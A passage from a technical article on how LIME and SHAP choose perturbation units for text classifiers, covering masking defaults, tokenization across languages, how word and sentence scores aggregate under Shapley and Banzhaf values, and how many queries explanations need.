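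When the bag-of-words switch is off, LIME replaces each removed word with a mask string, which by default is the nonsense word UNKWORDZ. When the switch is on, LIME deletes the word and ignores any mask string the user has set. Turning off the switch therefore changes both the unit and whether LIME deletes or replaces it. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, replacing words instead of deleting them could by itself noticeably alter LIME's precision. Using an empty mask string with the switch off avoids this problem, since LIME then deletes single occurrences.

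LIME's character-level option is off by default. Turning it on makes every character a unit, including spaces and punctuation. But if the bag-of-words option stays on, LIME removes all copies of a character together, such as every "e" in the text. To remove individual occurrences, the user has to turn the character-level option on and the bag-of-words option off.

These details apply to the Python library. The R package lime splits text by a different rule, so it may divide the same review into different units.

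### SHAP's text masker

SHAP hides text using a separate component called a masker. The text masker relies on a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into the tokens a language model reads. Tokens are mostly common words, punctuation marks and fragments of rarer words (subwords). The masker has no fixed tokenizer or mask token by default, according to both SHAP's documentation and its latest version.

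The same classifier can get explanations in different units, depending on how the user passes it to SHAP. If the classifier is a pipeline from the Transformers library, SHAP takes the tokenizer from the pipeline. The blog post *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* traces this process through the code of versions 0.39 and 0.40. If the classifier is an ordinary Python function, SHAP cannot find a tokenizer, and the user has to choose one. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* shows three ways to do so. Passing the model's own tokenizer gives subword units, while passing a splitting pattern or a hand-written function gives words.

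SHAP's text masker splits text into words if the user creates it without a tokenizer. In an example from the blog post *SHAP源码之Masker*, "Hello, world! My name is Yiling He." has seven units, one for each word and none for punctuation alone. In the code of versions 0.39 and 0.40, each unit extends to the start of the next, so hiding "Hello" also hides the comma, which LIME would leave in place.

SHAP scores every occurrence of a word separately. In the custom-tokenizer tutorial, SHAP explains an emotion classifier's score for "sadness" on a text in which "so" and "from" each occur twice. The two scores for "so" are −0.326 and −0.081, and those for "from" are 0.145 and −0.033. By default, LIME would give each word a single score, which couldn't show that "from" had opposite effects in the two places.

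SHAP replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's own mask token if it has one, and otherwise with three dots. Another setting controls whether consecutive hidden tokens become one mask or several. Its default is "auto", which the documentation does not explain. In the same trace, SHAP did not merge masks for that model, since eleven hidden tokens produced eleven mask tokens. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, which uses the language model GPT-2, explicitly sets the mask to three dots and turns merging on. Merging hides how much text is missing. For example, "The plot was not good" might become "The plot ...", and so might a longer sentence with thirty words hidden after "The plot". Separate masks preserve the length, but they give the classifier long runs of mask tokens as input.

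| Software and setting | Unit | Repeated units | What replaces a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | Word | Removed together | Nothing |
| LIME, bag-of-words switch off | Word | Separate | UNKWORDZ |
| LIME, character level on | Character | Removed together | Nothing |
| LIME, character level on and bag-of-words switch off | Character | Separate | A null character |
| SHAP, language model's tokenizer | Subword token | Separate | The tokenizer's mask token, if it has one |
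| SHAP, no tokenizer | Word | Separate | Three dots |

If SHAP runs the classifier only a few times, it may treat a whole stretch of text as a single unit instead of testing each of these units separately.

### One review, split six ways

The invented review "The plot was not good. The acting was realy good." contains a repeated word, a negation and a misspelling. Each removal in the table deletes the unit without replacing it.

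| Unit | Units in the review | Number | Unit removed | Remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | T, h, e, space, p, l, o, t, and so on | 49 | One "o" in the first "good" | The plot was not god. The acting was realy good. |
| Distinct characters | The same, without repeats | 19 | "o" | The plt was nt gd. The acting was realy gd. |
| Subword tokens | The, plot, was, not, good, full stop, The, acting, was, real, y, good, full stop | 13 | "y" | The plot was not good. The acting was real good. |
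| Word occurrences | The, plot, was, not, good, The, acting, was, realy, good | 10 | The first "good" | The plot was not . The acting was realy good. |
| Distinct words | The, plot, was, not, good, acting, realy | 7 | "good" | The plot was not . The acting was realy . |
| Sentences | The two sentences | 2 | The first sentence | The acting was realy good. |

The split of "realy" into "real" and "y" is only an illustration, since tokenizers differ. The count of 13 excludes the markers that many tokenizers add at the start and end of a text.

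Suppose a classifier's score for "positive" adds 2 for each "good", or subtracts 2 if "not" comes directly before it. The whole review scores 0. We can calculate exact Shapley values for three of the splits as we did for "not good" in the first section.

| Unit | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Distinct words | good 2, not −2, all others 0 |
| Word occurrences | first "good" 0, second "good" 2, not −2, all others 0 |
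| Sentences | first sentence −2, second sentence 2 |

When each distinct word gets one score, "good" appears to count in the film's favour, but a reader can't tell where in the review that effect comes from. Scoring each occurrence separately shows that it comes from the second "good". The first gets zero because it raises the classifier's score when "not" is absent and lowers it when "not" is present. The sentence scores show most clearly that the remark about the plot counts against the film and the remark about the acting counts for it, but they don't show which words are responsible. All three lists are correct, but a developer checking whether the classifier handles negation would want the word occurrences, while someone who only needs to find the criticism would do better with the sentences.

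The misspelling is harder to test. If the classifier gives "realy" a high score, a word-level explanation can't show whether the classifier is responding to the word's meaning or its spelling. Character units can show which letters matter, but neither LIME nor SHAP can correct the word to "really" and compare the scores, because both methods only remove or mask existing text and the correction adds an "l".

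### Characters

Character units make most sense for a classifier that itself uses character n-grams, which are short strings of characters. Such a classifier can respond to a prefix, an ending or a habitual misspelling, and a word-level explanation hides this. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for another Python library with its own version of LIME, shows this with a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into four subjects using strings of four and five characters. The classifier has an accuracy of 88%. Because it is a linear formula, ELI5 can read its weights directly, and these provide the kind of ground truth that Ribeiro and colleagues used for simple classifiers.

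The post is about kidney stones, and the classifier gives it a 0.565 probability of belonging to the medical newsgroup. The tutorial tries four ways of altering the text. In the table, accuracy is how often the surrogate and the classifier predict the same class on new altered texts, with more weight on those close to the original. KL divergence measures the difference between their predicted probabilities and is 0 when they match.

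| Units removed | Altered texts | Accuracy | KL divergence | Surrogate's probability for the original post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 5,000 | 0.924 | 0.020 | 0.576 |
| Characters | 5,000 | 0.557 | 0.221 | 0.366 |
| Characters | 50,000 | 0.860 | 0.060 | 0.630 |
| At most three characters per text | 5,000 | 0.999 | 0.710 | 0.958 |

With 5,000 altered texts, the character-level explanation correctly showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered, but the rest of the explanation was noisy. Using ten times as many texts improved the fit but took more computing time than training the classifier. The good fit in the final row is misleading. Removing at most three characters made only small changes, such as "recal" for "recall" and "ain" for "pain". Almost all of the altered texts probably stayed in the medical class, so the surrogate could predict the class nearly every time while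 getting the probabilities badly wrong.

Word removal has the best KL divergence, although the classifier doesn't use words. The tutorial treats this as a failure that the fit may not reveal, because the surrogate only has to match the classifier on texts with whole words missing. The warning is fair, but the word scores are probably better than it suggests. The classifier's strings never cross from one word into the next, so deleting a word removes exactly the strings inside it. The word's score can then reasonably summarize what those strings contribute together, although it can't show which part of "medication" matters.

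The surrogate's fit does reveal some failures. In another test from the ELI5 tutorial, a rule assigned a post to medicine if it contained "medication" or had an odd number of characters. The explanation included "medication" but not the length, and the surrogate's accuracy dropped to 0.79. Adding a feature for odd or even length to the surrogate raised its accuracy to 1.00. Length is a property of the whole text, so it will not appear in a list of scores for parts of the text, whatever the unit.

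ELI5's default surrogate also scores pairs of neighbouring words, although the explainer removes words one at a time. "Not good" can therefore receive its own score without being a perturbation unit. LIME's library doesn't score pairs by default, so two programs can both run "LIME on words" and produce different kinds of explanation.

Character scores are harder to interpret when the classifier takes subword tokens as input. Deleting the "t" from "acting" leaves "acing", which the tokenizer may turn into completely different tokens. The score for "t" then measures the effect of replacing one word with another rather than the contribution of a letter.

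### Subword tokens

Subword units match the classifier's input, so in the review they can show whether a classifier responds to "realy" because of the fragment "real". But tokenizers split text mainly by how often strings occur, not by meaning, so many fragments are useless to a reader.

Tokens that are only part of a word are hard to remove cleanly. By default, SHAP's masker returns the altered text as a string, which the classifier then tokenizes again. If SHAP masks "real" in "realy", the remaining "y" follows a mask token and becomes the start of a word. Many tokenizers use different tokens for the same letters at the start of a word and inside one, so the classifier may read a "y" token that was not in its original input. The measured effect combines the loss of "real" with this change.

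The masker can return token numbers instead of a string, which leaves the unmasked tokens unchanged. Similarly, the explanation library ferret runs LIME on a list of token numbers and replaces UNKWORDZ with the number of the model's mask token. Passing a tokenizer directly to LIME is less reliable, because LIME searches for each piece in the original text and stops with an error if it can't find one. This error occurs with tokenizers that convert text to lower case or put a marker in front of fragments inside words.

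Researchers can perturb subword tokens and still report readable results by adding up the token scores for each word. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) used SHAP to compare two classifiers that label news sentences as biased or unbiased. The procedure scores each token, groups the tokens into words using the tokenizer's boundary markers and the original text, and adds up the scores in each group. If "flippantly" consists of two tokens with scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the word gets 0.3. The word scores still sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the full text and its output for the fully masked text, but they may differ from the scores the words would have received if each had been perturbed as a single unit.

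Some of Ghosh's results depend on this step. For one classifier, the average absolute score per word was higher in sentences it wrongly labelled as biased than in those it correctly labelled as biased. If a word has two tokens with scores of 0.3 and −0.3, the average absolute score is 0.3 over tokens but 0 over words. Ghosh reports the comparison only for words, and it might look different for tokens.

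The paper also shows how easy it is to overlook the defaults. Ghosh describes a background dataset, taken from the test set, that establishes the baseline for the scores. SHAP's text masker instead produces one altered text for each mask and, according to the documentation, does no averaging, so the baseline should be the model's output for a text made up of mask tokens.

### Turkish words and right-to-left scripts

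An explainer can remove the English word "not" on its own, but Turkish often puts the negation inside the verb. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) divides *gelmeyecekti* ("was not going to come") into *gel* (come), *me* (not), *yecek* (future) and *ti* (past). A word-level explainer can only remove the whole verb, so it can't show whether the classifier took account of the negation.

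Subword units help only if the tokenizer cuts words in the right places. Altinok warns that standard tokenizers often break up stems and blur the boundaries of suffixes. If a tokenizer cut the verb into *gelm*, *eyecek* and *ti*, no unit would correspond to the negation, and adding up the scores, as Ghosh does, would again give one score for the whole verb. Even a tokenizer that cuts in the right places produces many more units than there are words. In one of Altinok's examples, five words and a full stop become 13 tokens.

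Altinok studies tokenizers, but the evaluation data would also be useful for work on explanations. The data list Turkish words with their stems and suffixes, and an explainer could use these divisions as its units. The data could also provide ground truth for parts of words. If a classifier has to tell negated verbs from other verbs, for example, grammar determines which suffix is the evidence, much as it determined the relevant noun in the test on singular and plural verbs.

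LIME's default splitting expression causes more basic problems in some languages. Chinese has no spaces between words, so everything between two punctuation marks becomes a single "word". Python's pattern does not count Arabic's optional vowel marks as letters, so LIME cuts a word wherever a mark appears.

Right-to-left scripts pose a separate display problem. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined LIME and SHAP plots for hate speech and offensive language classifiers in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The scores were valid, but the plotting software drew letters in the wrong order and, in the three languages that use Arabic script, failed to join them. It also laid out the plots from left to right.

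Zia and Malik measured the damage by drawing 200 words per language as plot labels, running text-recognition software on them, and counting the errors. An error rate of 0 means the software recovered every word, and a rate near 1 means it recovered almost nothing. The common workaround shown in the table replaces letters with their joined forms and reverses their order before plotting. SHAP-RTL is Zia and Malik's own package. The reference column gives the error rate for larger, correctly drawn text, because the software's accuracy varies across the four languages.

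| Language | Default plots | Common workaround | SHAP-RTL | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 | 0.374 |

The workaround fails for Urdu because it uses special characters that the usual Urdu fonts lack. SHAP-RTL's remaining errors in Urdu probably come from the recognition software, because the reference is no better. The package still leaves the layout left to right.

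Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed the plotting library's default labels for Arabic and Persian. But it also reverses the effect of the workaround in all four languages, so programs that still use the workaround now draw the labels incorrectly without displaying an error. Anyone who asks Urdu or Arabic speakers to judge LIME or SHAP explanations should check the plots first, because a low rating may reflect the lettering and not the scores.

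## Why scores for small units do not add up to scores for large ones

Ghosh added up token scores to score each word, and QUACKIE adds up word scores from LIME and SHAP to score each sentence. An explainer can instead remove whole sentences and score each one directly. The two methods can give different sentences the highest score, even if every calculation is exact.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, call a sentence's score indirect if it is the sum of its token scores, and direct if the explainer computes it by removing only whole sentences. They justify the indirect score on the grounds that SHAP scores sum to the classifier's output and on the common assumption that features are independent. This isn't enough to justify it, because the SHAP property fixes the total of the sentence scores but not how that total is divided among them. Independence affects how an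 explainer should fill in missing features, but a classifier can still respond to a combination of words from different sentences.

### When the two scores agree

We can write the classifier's score for any altered text as a sum of interactions. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the words in $S$ remain, measured relative to the empty text. Then

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T ,$$

where $w_T$ is the amount that the words in $T$ add when all of them are present, beyond what smaller groups of the same words add. (Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend.) For the review "not good" in the first section, the weights are 0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "good" and 1.2 for the pair, which sum to 0.7.

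The Shapley value divides each weight $w$ equally among the $s$ words involved, so each word gets $w/s$. The split is equal because, when words are added in random order, an interaction takes effect once its last word is added, and each of its words is equally likely to be last. In "not good", half of 1.2 goes to each word, giving 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, as before.

A sentence that holds $g$ of the $s$ words therefore gets an indirect score of $w \cdot g/s$ from this interaction. For direct scores, the sentences arrive as blocks. If the interaction has words in $m$ sentences, it takes effect when the last of those sentences arrives, and each of them gets $w/m$. Adding up all the interactions gives

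$$\text{indirect}(A) = \sum_{T} w_T\,\frac{g_T}{s_T}, \qquad \text{direct}(A) = \sum_{T \text{ with words in } A} \frac{w_T}{m_T}.$$

| Where the words are | Indirect shares | Direct shares |
|---|---|---|
| All in sentence A | 1 | 1 |
| One in A, one in B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Two in A, two in B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Two in A, one in B | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Eight in A, one in B, one in C | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

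An interaction causes word scores and sentence scores to disagree only if it involves at least three words, spread unevenly over two or more sentences.

An explainer might also merge the words of one sentence and leave all other words separate. The interaction then needs $s-g+1$ units, the merged sentence and the $s-g$ words outside it, so the sentence gets $w/(s-g+1)$. This equals the indirect score when

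$$\frac{g}{s} = \frac{1}{s-g+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (g-1)(s-g) = 0 .$$

The scores agree if the sentence contains one of the words, all of them, or none, in which case both scores are zero. Otherwise, merging shrinks the sentence's share. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the same formula for voters and shows that merging is a disadvantage when a decision needs everyone's consent. If ten voters must all agree, four separate voters have 0.4 of the power between them, but a bloc of the same four has only 1/7.

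### A reversal

Suppose a spam filter receives the email "Claim your prize. Now!" It adds 1 to the spam score if all four words are present and another 0.3 if "now" is present. No other word or combination affects the score, so the email scores 1.3.

Each word gets a quarter of the four-word interaction, and "now" also gets its own 0.3. The direct scores depend on only two orders. If "Claim your prize" comes first, it adds nothing and "Now!" then adds 1.3. If "Now!" comes first, it adds 0.3 and "Claim your prize" then adds 1.

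| Score | Claim your prize. | Now! | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect (sum of word scores) | 0.75 | 0.55 | Claim your prize. |
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.8 | Now! |
| Maximum word score | 0.25 | 0.55 | Now! |

The indirect and direct scores both total 1.3 and describe the same filter, but they rank the sentences in opposite orders. A benchmark like QUACKIE, which has one correct sentence per text, would have to count one of the two rankings as wrong.

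The two scores can have opposite signs too. If the words "claim your prize" also lowered the score by 0.6 whenever all three were present, the first sentence's indirect score would be 0.15 and its direct score −0.1. The sentence would then count as evidence of spam by the indirect score and as evidence against it by the direct score.

Indirect scores also depend on the tokenizer. If it splits "prize" into two tokens and the filter needs both, the first sentence holds four of the five units. Its indirect score rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and that of "Now!" falls from 0.55 to 0.5. The direct scores stay the same because they don't depend on how many tokens a sentence contains. Summed scores may therefore not be comparable across classifiers with different tokenizers.

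### Results on groups of features

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) studies direct scores for groups of features. It proves that direct and indirect scores agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. A text classifier that scored each sentence separately and added the results would satisfy the second condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the scores still agree when pairwise interactions between groups violate the second one.

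They also compared the two scores in simulations with ten features. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not increase the difference, as expected from the derivation. But with a more complicated formula for the pairwise interactions, they found a large difference even when the features were independent. The derivation rules this out for exact scores, because each interaction still involves only two features. The difference probably comes from approximating the scores with 1,000 random samples, or from an error in the simulation.

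Jullum and colleagues found that when features were correlated, a group's score differed from the sum of its features' scores even for a linear model. Like Lundberg and Lee, they average over the missing features given the known ones. A known feature then also carries information about the missing ones, which creates interactions that are not in the model. An explainer that only deletes words doesn't add these interactions.

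Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, derive the difference between direct and indirect scores for a related measure, which divides up a model's accuracy instead of its output. They find that effects within a group and two-way effects cancel, and they suggest using what remains to measure more complex interactions between groups. A nonzero difference between exact scores shows that such interactions exist, but they can also exist when the difference is zero, because an interaction among four words, two in each of two sentences, contributes nothing to it.

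Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, argue that summing is wrong in one common case. Many models store a category such as marital status as a set of yes-or-no variables, and users add up the scores of those variables. They prove that scoring the set directly gives the score the original category would have received, while summing generally does not. They trained a random forest on census data with four such categories and explained 5,000 predictions. The choice between summing and scoring the set directly changed the ranking of the categories in 10% of cases.

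Their argument is convincing for marital status because the yes-or-no variables together just store one fact. It applies fairly well to subword tokens, since "real" and "y" are pieces of one misspelled word. It is weaker for the words of a sentence, because a writer could have included or left out each one separately.

Merging also has the drawback that it can change the scores of features outside the merged group, even though their influence has not changed. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) points this out and regards it as counterintuitive. In the spam example, the score of "now" rises from 0.55 to 0.8 because three other words have been merged. When the total is fixed and the merged group's share shrinks, the combined score of the remaining features must rise.

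Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, object to both summing and merging. In their example, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Both methods give a score of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C, even though losing A and C stops all production and losing A and B stops only half. They instead remove the members of a group one at a time, recompute the Shapley values after each removal, and add up the scores the members had just before they were removed. They prove that the order of removal doesn't matter. With this method, the pair A and B gets 1/2, and the pair A and C gets 1.

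In the spam example, this method gives "Claim your prize" a score of 0.25, because "your" and "prize" contribute nothing once "claim" is gone. It gives "Now!" a score of 0.55. These scores make sense as a measure of damage, but they sum to 0.8 instead of 1.3.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is the best-known score with a guarantee about merging. Like the Shapley value, it averages the change in output when a unit joins a group of others, but it gives every possible group the same weight:

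$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value of unit $i$ is the average effect of adding it when each other unit has an independent 1/2 chance of being kept. If an interaction of $s$ words adds $w$ to the classifier's output only when all of them are present, each word makes a difference only when the other $s-1$ are kept. This has probability $1/2^{s-1}$, so each word scores $w/2^{s-1}$. If two of the words are merged into one unit, only $s-2$ others have to be present, and the merged unit scores $w/2^{s-2}$, exactly the sum of the two original scores.

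Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, characterised the Banzhaf value using a requirement of this kind, now called 2-efficiency. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports that, in the large family of averages it considers, only the Banzhaf value has this property and only the Shapley value has scores that always sum to the total output. No score in that family therefore has both properties. In the spam example, the Banzhaf scores are 0.125 for each of the first three words and 0.425 for "now", a total of 0.8.

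The guarantee covers only one merger of two units, so it doesn't ensure that word scores add up to sentence scores. Merging "claim" and "your" gives a unit with a score of 0.25, the sum of their scores, but it also raises the score of "prize" from 0.125 to 0.25. Merging that unit with "prize" then gives 0.5, whereas the original three scores sum to 0.375. In general, merging $k$ words of an interaction gives a unit with $2^{k-1}$ times the score of a single word, whereas the sum of the words' scores is $k$ times that score. The two are equal only when $k$ is 1 or 2.

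Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for units in fixed groups, avoid the discrepancy because the scores within each group sum to the score the group gets when it is treated as a single unit.

### What LIME's coefficients measure

The formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau make it possible to work out what LIME's coefficients measure for two simple kinds of classifier.

The first is a rule that outputs 1 if $p$ particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Let $\alpha_p$ be the average, over LIME's altered texts, of the closeness weight multiplied by 1 if $p$ given words all survive and by 0 if they don't. In a text with many distinct words, the coefficient of each word in the rule is approximately

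$$\frac{\alpha_p - \alpha_{p+1}}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2},$$

and the other words get coefficients near zero. If the kernel is very wide, all altered texts count equally, $\alpha_p$ is about $1/(p+1)$, and the coefficient becomes $6/((p+1)(p+2))$. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the default kernel.

| Words in the rule | Shapley value of each | LIME, very wide kernel | LIME, default kernel |
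|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For a four-word rule, the coefficients sum to 0.8 with a very wide kernel and about 1.25 with the default one, although the rule outputs 1 in both cases.

Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that LIME's coefficients for the sum of two classifiers are the sums of its coefficients for each. We can therefore use the table for the spam filter, which is a four-word rule plus 0.3 times a one-word rule. If the filter's two sentences are part of a long email whose other words don't affect the score, the default kernel gives "Claim your prize" an indirect score of about 0.94 and "Now!" about 0.61. With whole sentences as units, the four-word rule becomes a two-sentence rule, and the direct scores are about 0.63 and 0.93, so the ranking reverses for LIME as it does for Shapley values.

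The other kind of classifier is a linear formula applied to TF-IDF values. The TF-IDF value of a word is its number of occurrences $m_j$ multiplied by a measure of its rarity $r_j$, and then rescaled so that the squares of all values in the text sum to 1. If $\lambda_j$ is the classifier's weight for word $j$, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME's coefficient is approximately

$$1.36 \cdot \lambda_j \cdot \frac{m_j r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 r_k^2}} .$$

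Each word's coefficient is about 1.36 times what the word contributes to the classifier's output, because deleting words increases the rescaled values of the remaining words. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a text in which no word dominates, but the formula also matched 100 runs with default settings on a text with 29 distinct words. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking is correct, but the coefficients sum to about 1.36 times the output.

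Both results affect repeated words, which LIME removes together by default. With the linear classifier, a word that occurs ten times gets ten times the coefficient of an equally rare word that occurs once and has the same weight. With a rule that only checks whether "refund" is present, the coefficient is 1 however often the word occurs. If each occurrence is a separate unit and "refund" occurs twice, either occurrence is enough for the rule, and the default kernel gives each a coefficient of about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so the two sum to about 0.73 instead of 1.

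A score for a distinct word also can't be added to a sentence total without further assumptions, because it covers every occurrence of the word, and these may be in different sentences. In the review "The plot was not good. The acting was realy good.", the Shapley values for distinct words were 2 for "good" and −2 for "not". Adding them up by sentence counts "good" twice and gives the sentences 0 and 2. Adding up the scores for separate occurrences gives −2 and 2, which match the direct scores. Indirect sentence scores from LIME should therefore be computed with its bag-of-words option turned off.

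### Two different questions

A direct score measures what a sentence contributes when it can only be kept or removed whole, while an indirect score measures how much credit its words receive when each word can be kept or removed separately. Someone deciding which sentence to cut from the spam email needs the direct scores, which show that cutting "Now!" lowers the spam score from 1.3 to 0, while cutting "Claim your prize" lowers it only to 0.3. Word scores are better for finding the wording that affects the filter's output.

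Rychener and colleagues say that explanations at different granularities are inherently different. In one negative film review, LIME and their sentence-level explainer, GUTEK, both identified "worst" as important. GUTEK's sentence also showed that the word described the villain rather than the screenplay, but LIME's single word was quicker to take in.

This complicates the comparison of GUTEK and LIME on QUACKIE, where GUTEK scores sentences directly and LIME's sentence scores are derived from word scores. GUTEK's large lead may come partly from this difference, because QUACKIE evaluates scores for whole sentences. It is hard to say how much, because nobody can compute exact word-level scores for passages of well over a hundred words.

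A disagreement between direct and indirect scores therefore does not by itself show that either is wrong. For SHAP, a better check is to compare the totals, which should be equal. If they differ, the software may have an error, or the two runs may have represented the empty text differently, for example with a hundred mask tokens in one and none in the other.

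## How many queries each level of detail needs

The number of queries largely determines how much computation an explanation takes. Rychener and colleagues argue that a small number of queries gives a better estimate of the classifier's behaviour when the units are sentences rather than words. The Wikipedia passages in SQuAD 2.0 average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences. A text with $d$ units can be masked in $2^d$ ways, which gives about $2.8 \times 10^{41}$ altered texts for words and about 34 for sentences. Twenty queries cover 58% of the altered texts for sentences and practically none of those for words.

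The arithmetic is right, but coverage is high only because the passages are short. QUACKIE's Reddit posts average 8.8 sentences, which gives about 446 masks, so 20 queries cover less than 5% of them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explained a language model's answer to a question about a 128-sentence text, which has $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ sentence masks, and still identified the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. No query budget covers a noticeable share of those masks, so coverage can't determine whether an explanation succeeds.

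### Counting unknowns

If a classifier is additive, each unit adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of what else is in the text. An explainer can then calculate every unit's contribution exactly by running the full text once, and then once with each unit removed. This takes $d+1$ queries for $d$ units, which is 139 queries for 138 words or 6 for five sentences. Querying the rest of the neighbourhood would add no information.

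The rest of the neighbourhood matters only if units interact. In the notation of the previous section, the classifier's response has a weight $w_T$ for every group of units $T$. Determining all of these weights without knowing which are zero would require at least as many queries as there are weights.

| Largest group that interacts | Weights, 5 sentences | Weights, 138 words |
|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 6 | 139 |
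| Pairs | 16 | 9,592 |
| Groups of three | 26 | 438,128 |
| Any size | 32 | $3.5 \times 10^{41}$ |

Rychener and colleagues' argument applies to the last row. The first row already explains much of LIME's trouble on QUACKIE, where it had 10 or 100 queries, fewer than the 139 it would need for an average passage even if the classifier were additive. GUTEK's 10 queries exceed the six unknowns in an average SQuAD passage.

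GUTEK's own results fit this count. It tries the masks that remove the fewest sentences first, so with 10 queries it can't remove every sentence even once from a text with more than ten. Raising the budget to 100 improved its IoU on Classif by about 3 points on the two Wikipedia sets, 4 on newspaper articles, 6 on product reviews and 9 on Reddit posts, which have the most sentences. (The QA results for SQuAD 2.0 are identical at 10 and 100 queries on all three measures, and identical to those for New Wiki at 100, so a copying error seems likely.)

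### When interactions disturb the fit

LIME and SHAP estimate one score per unit, not every interaction, but interactions make those scores harder to estimate from a sample. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, worked out how much harder. Their variant of KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, samples every mask size with equal probability, whereas KernelSHAP more often samples masks that keep very few or very many units. Leverage SHAP also runs each mask together with its opposite, which keeps exactly the units that the first mask removes.

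With an average number of queries of order

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_i(\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2 .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the user chooses, and $\gamma$ compares the best additive formula's error with what it captures. $\gamma$ is zero for an additive classifier. For the review "not good" in the first section, the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0. They are off from the classifier's score by 0.6 on each one-word text, and each differs from an equal split by 0.35, so $\gamma$ is $0.6^2/0.35^2$, or about 2.9.

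The number of queries for a given accuracy therefore grows slightly faster than the number of units $d$, and also with $\gamma$. It doesn't grow with $2^d$ unless $\gamma$ does. Going from 5 sentences to 138 words multiplies $d\log d$ by about 85, a substantial increase but far smaller than the $2^{133}$-fold increase in the size of the neighbourhood. Sentence units can also lower $\gamma$, because interactions between words in the same sentence no longer disturb the fit.

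The theorem doesn't give the constants, but Musco and Witter's experiments provide some idea of them. They used eight tabular datasets and models made of decision trees, whose exact Shapley values they could compute. With 10 queries per feature, the median squared error, relative to the squared size of the scores, was at most 1.6% for the SHAP library's KernelSHAP and 0.9% for Leverage SHAP. Each tree had a depth of at most four, so no interaction involved more than four features, whereas a neural text classifier has no such limit. Accuracy fell for all the regression methods as $\gamma$ rose.

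### The query channel

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, look for a minimum number of queries that applies to every explainer. They treat the explanation as a message sent over a noisy channel. The explainer chooses masks, receives the classifier's outputs as signals, and has to decode from them which units matter.

If $k$ of the $d$ units matter and every set of $k$ units is equally likely, identifying the right set takes

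$$H(S) = \log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

bits of information. A query supplies a limited number of bits, and the largest possible number is the channel's capacity. Karakaya and Ercetin's main theorem concerns the ratio of $H(S)$ to the number of queries $T$. If that ratio stays above the capacity as the problem grows, the probability of naming exactly the right set falls to zero. This holds for any way of choosing masks and any way of analysing the outputs.

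To get usable formulas, they assume that the output is a sum of the scores of the units kept, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. One query with mask $z$ then supplies

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z^{\top}\Phi)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits, where $\Phi$ is the list of scores and the variance reflects how uncertain they are beforehand. If $C_{\max}$ is the largest value of this expression over all masks, the explainer needs

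$$T > \frac{k}{C_{\max}}\log_2\frac{d}{k} \quad\text{(sparse)}, \qquad T > \frac{d}{C_{\max}}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta} \quad\text{(dense)}.$$

The sparse bound applies to finding the $k$ units that matter, while the dense bound applies to scoring all $d$ units to a precision of $\delta$ when scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. Here $\delta$ is a step size, not a probability.

The table gives the exact entropy for a typical SQuAD passage, which we assume has 750 characters. If the signal's variance is three times that of the noise, each query supplies at most one bit, so the entropy in bits is also the minimum number of queries.

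| What the explainer has to find | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 sentences | 5 | 2.3 |
| 5 of 138 words | 388 million | 28.5 |
| 5 of 750 characters | $2.0 \times 10^{12}$ | 40.8 |
| 25 of 750 characters | $3 \times 10^{46}$ | 154.5 |

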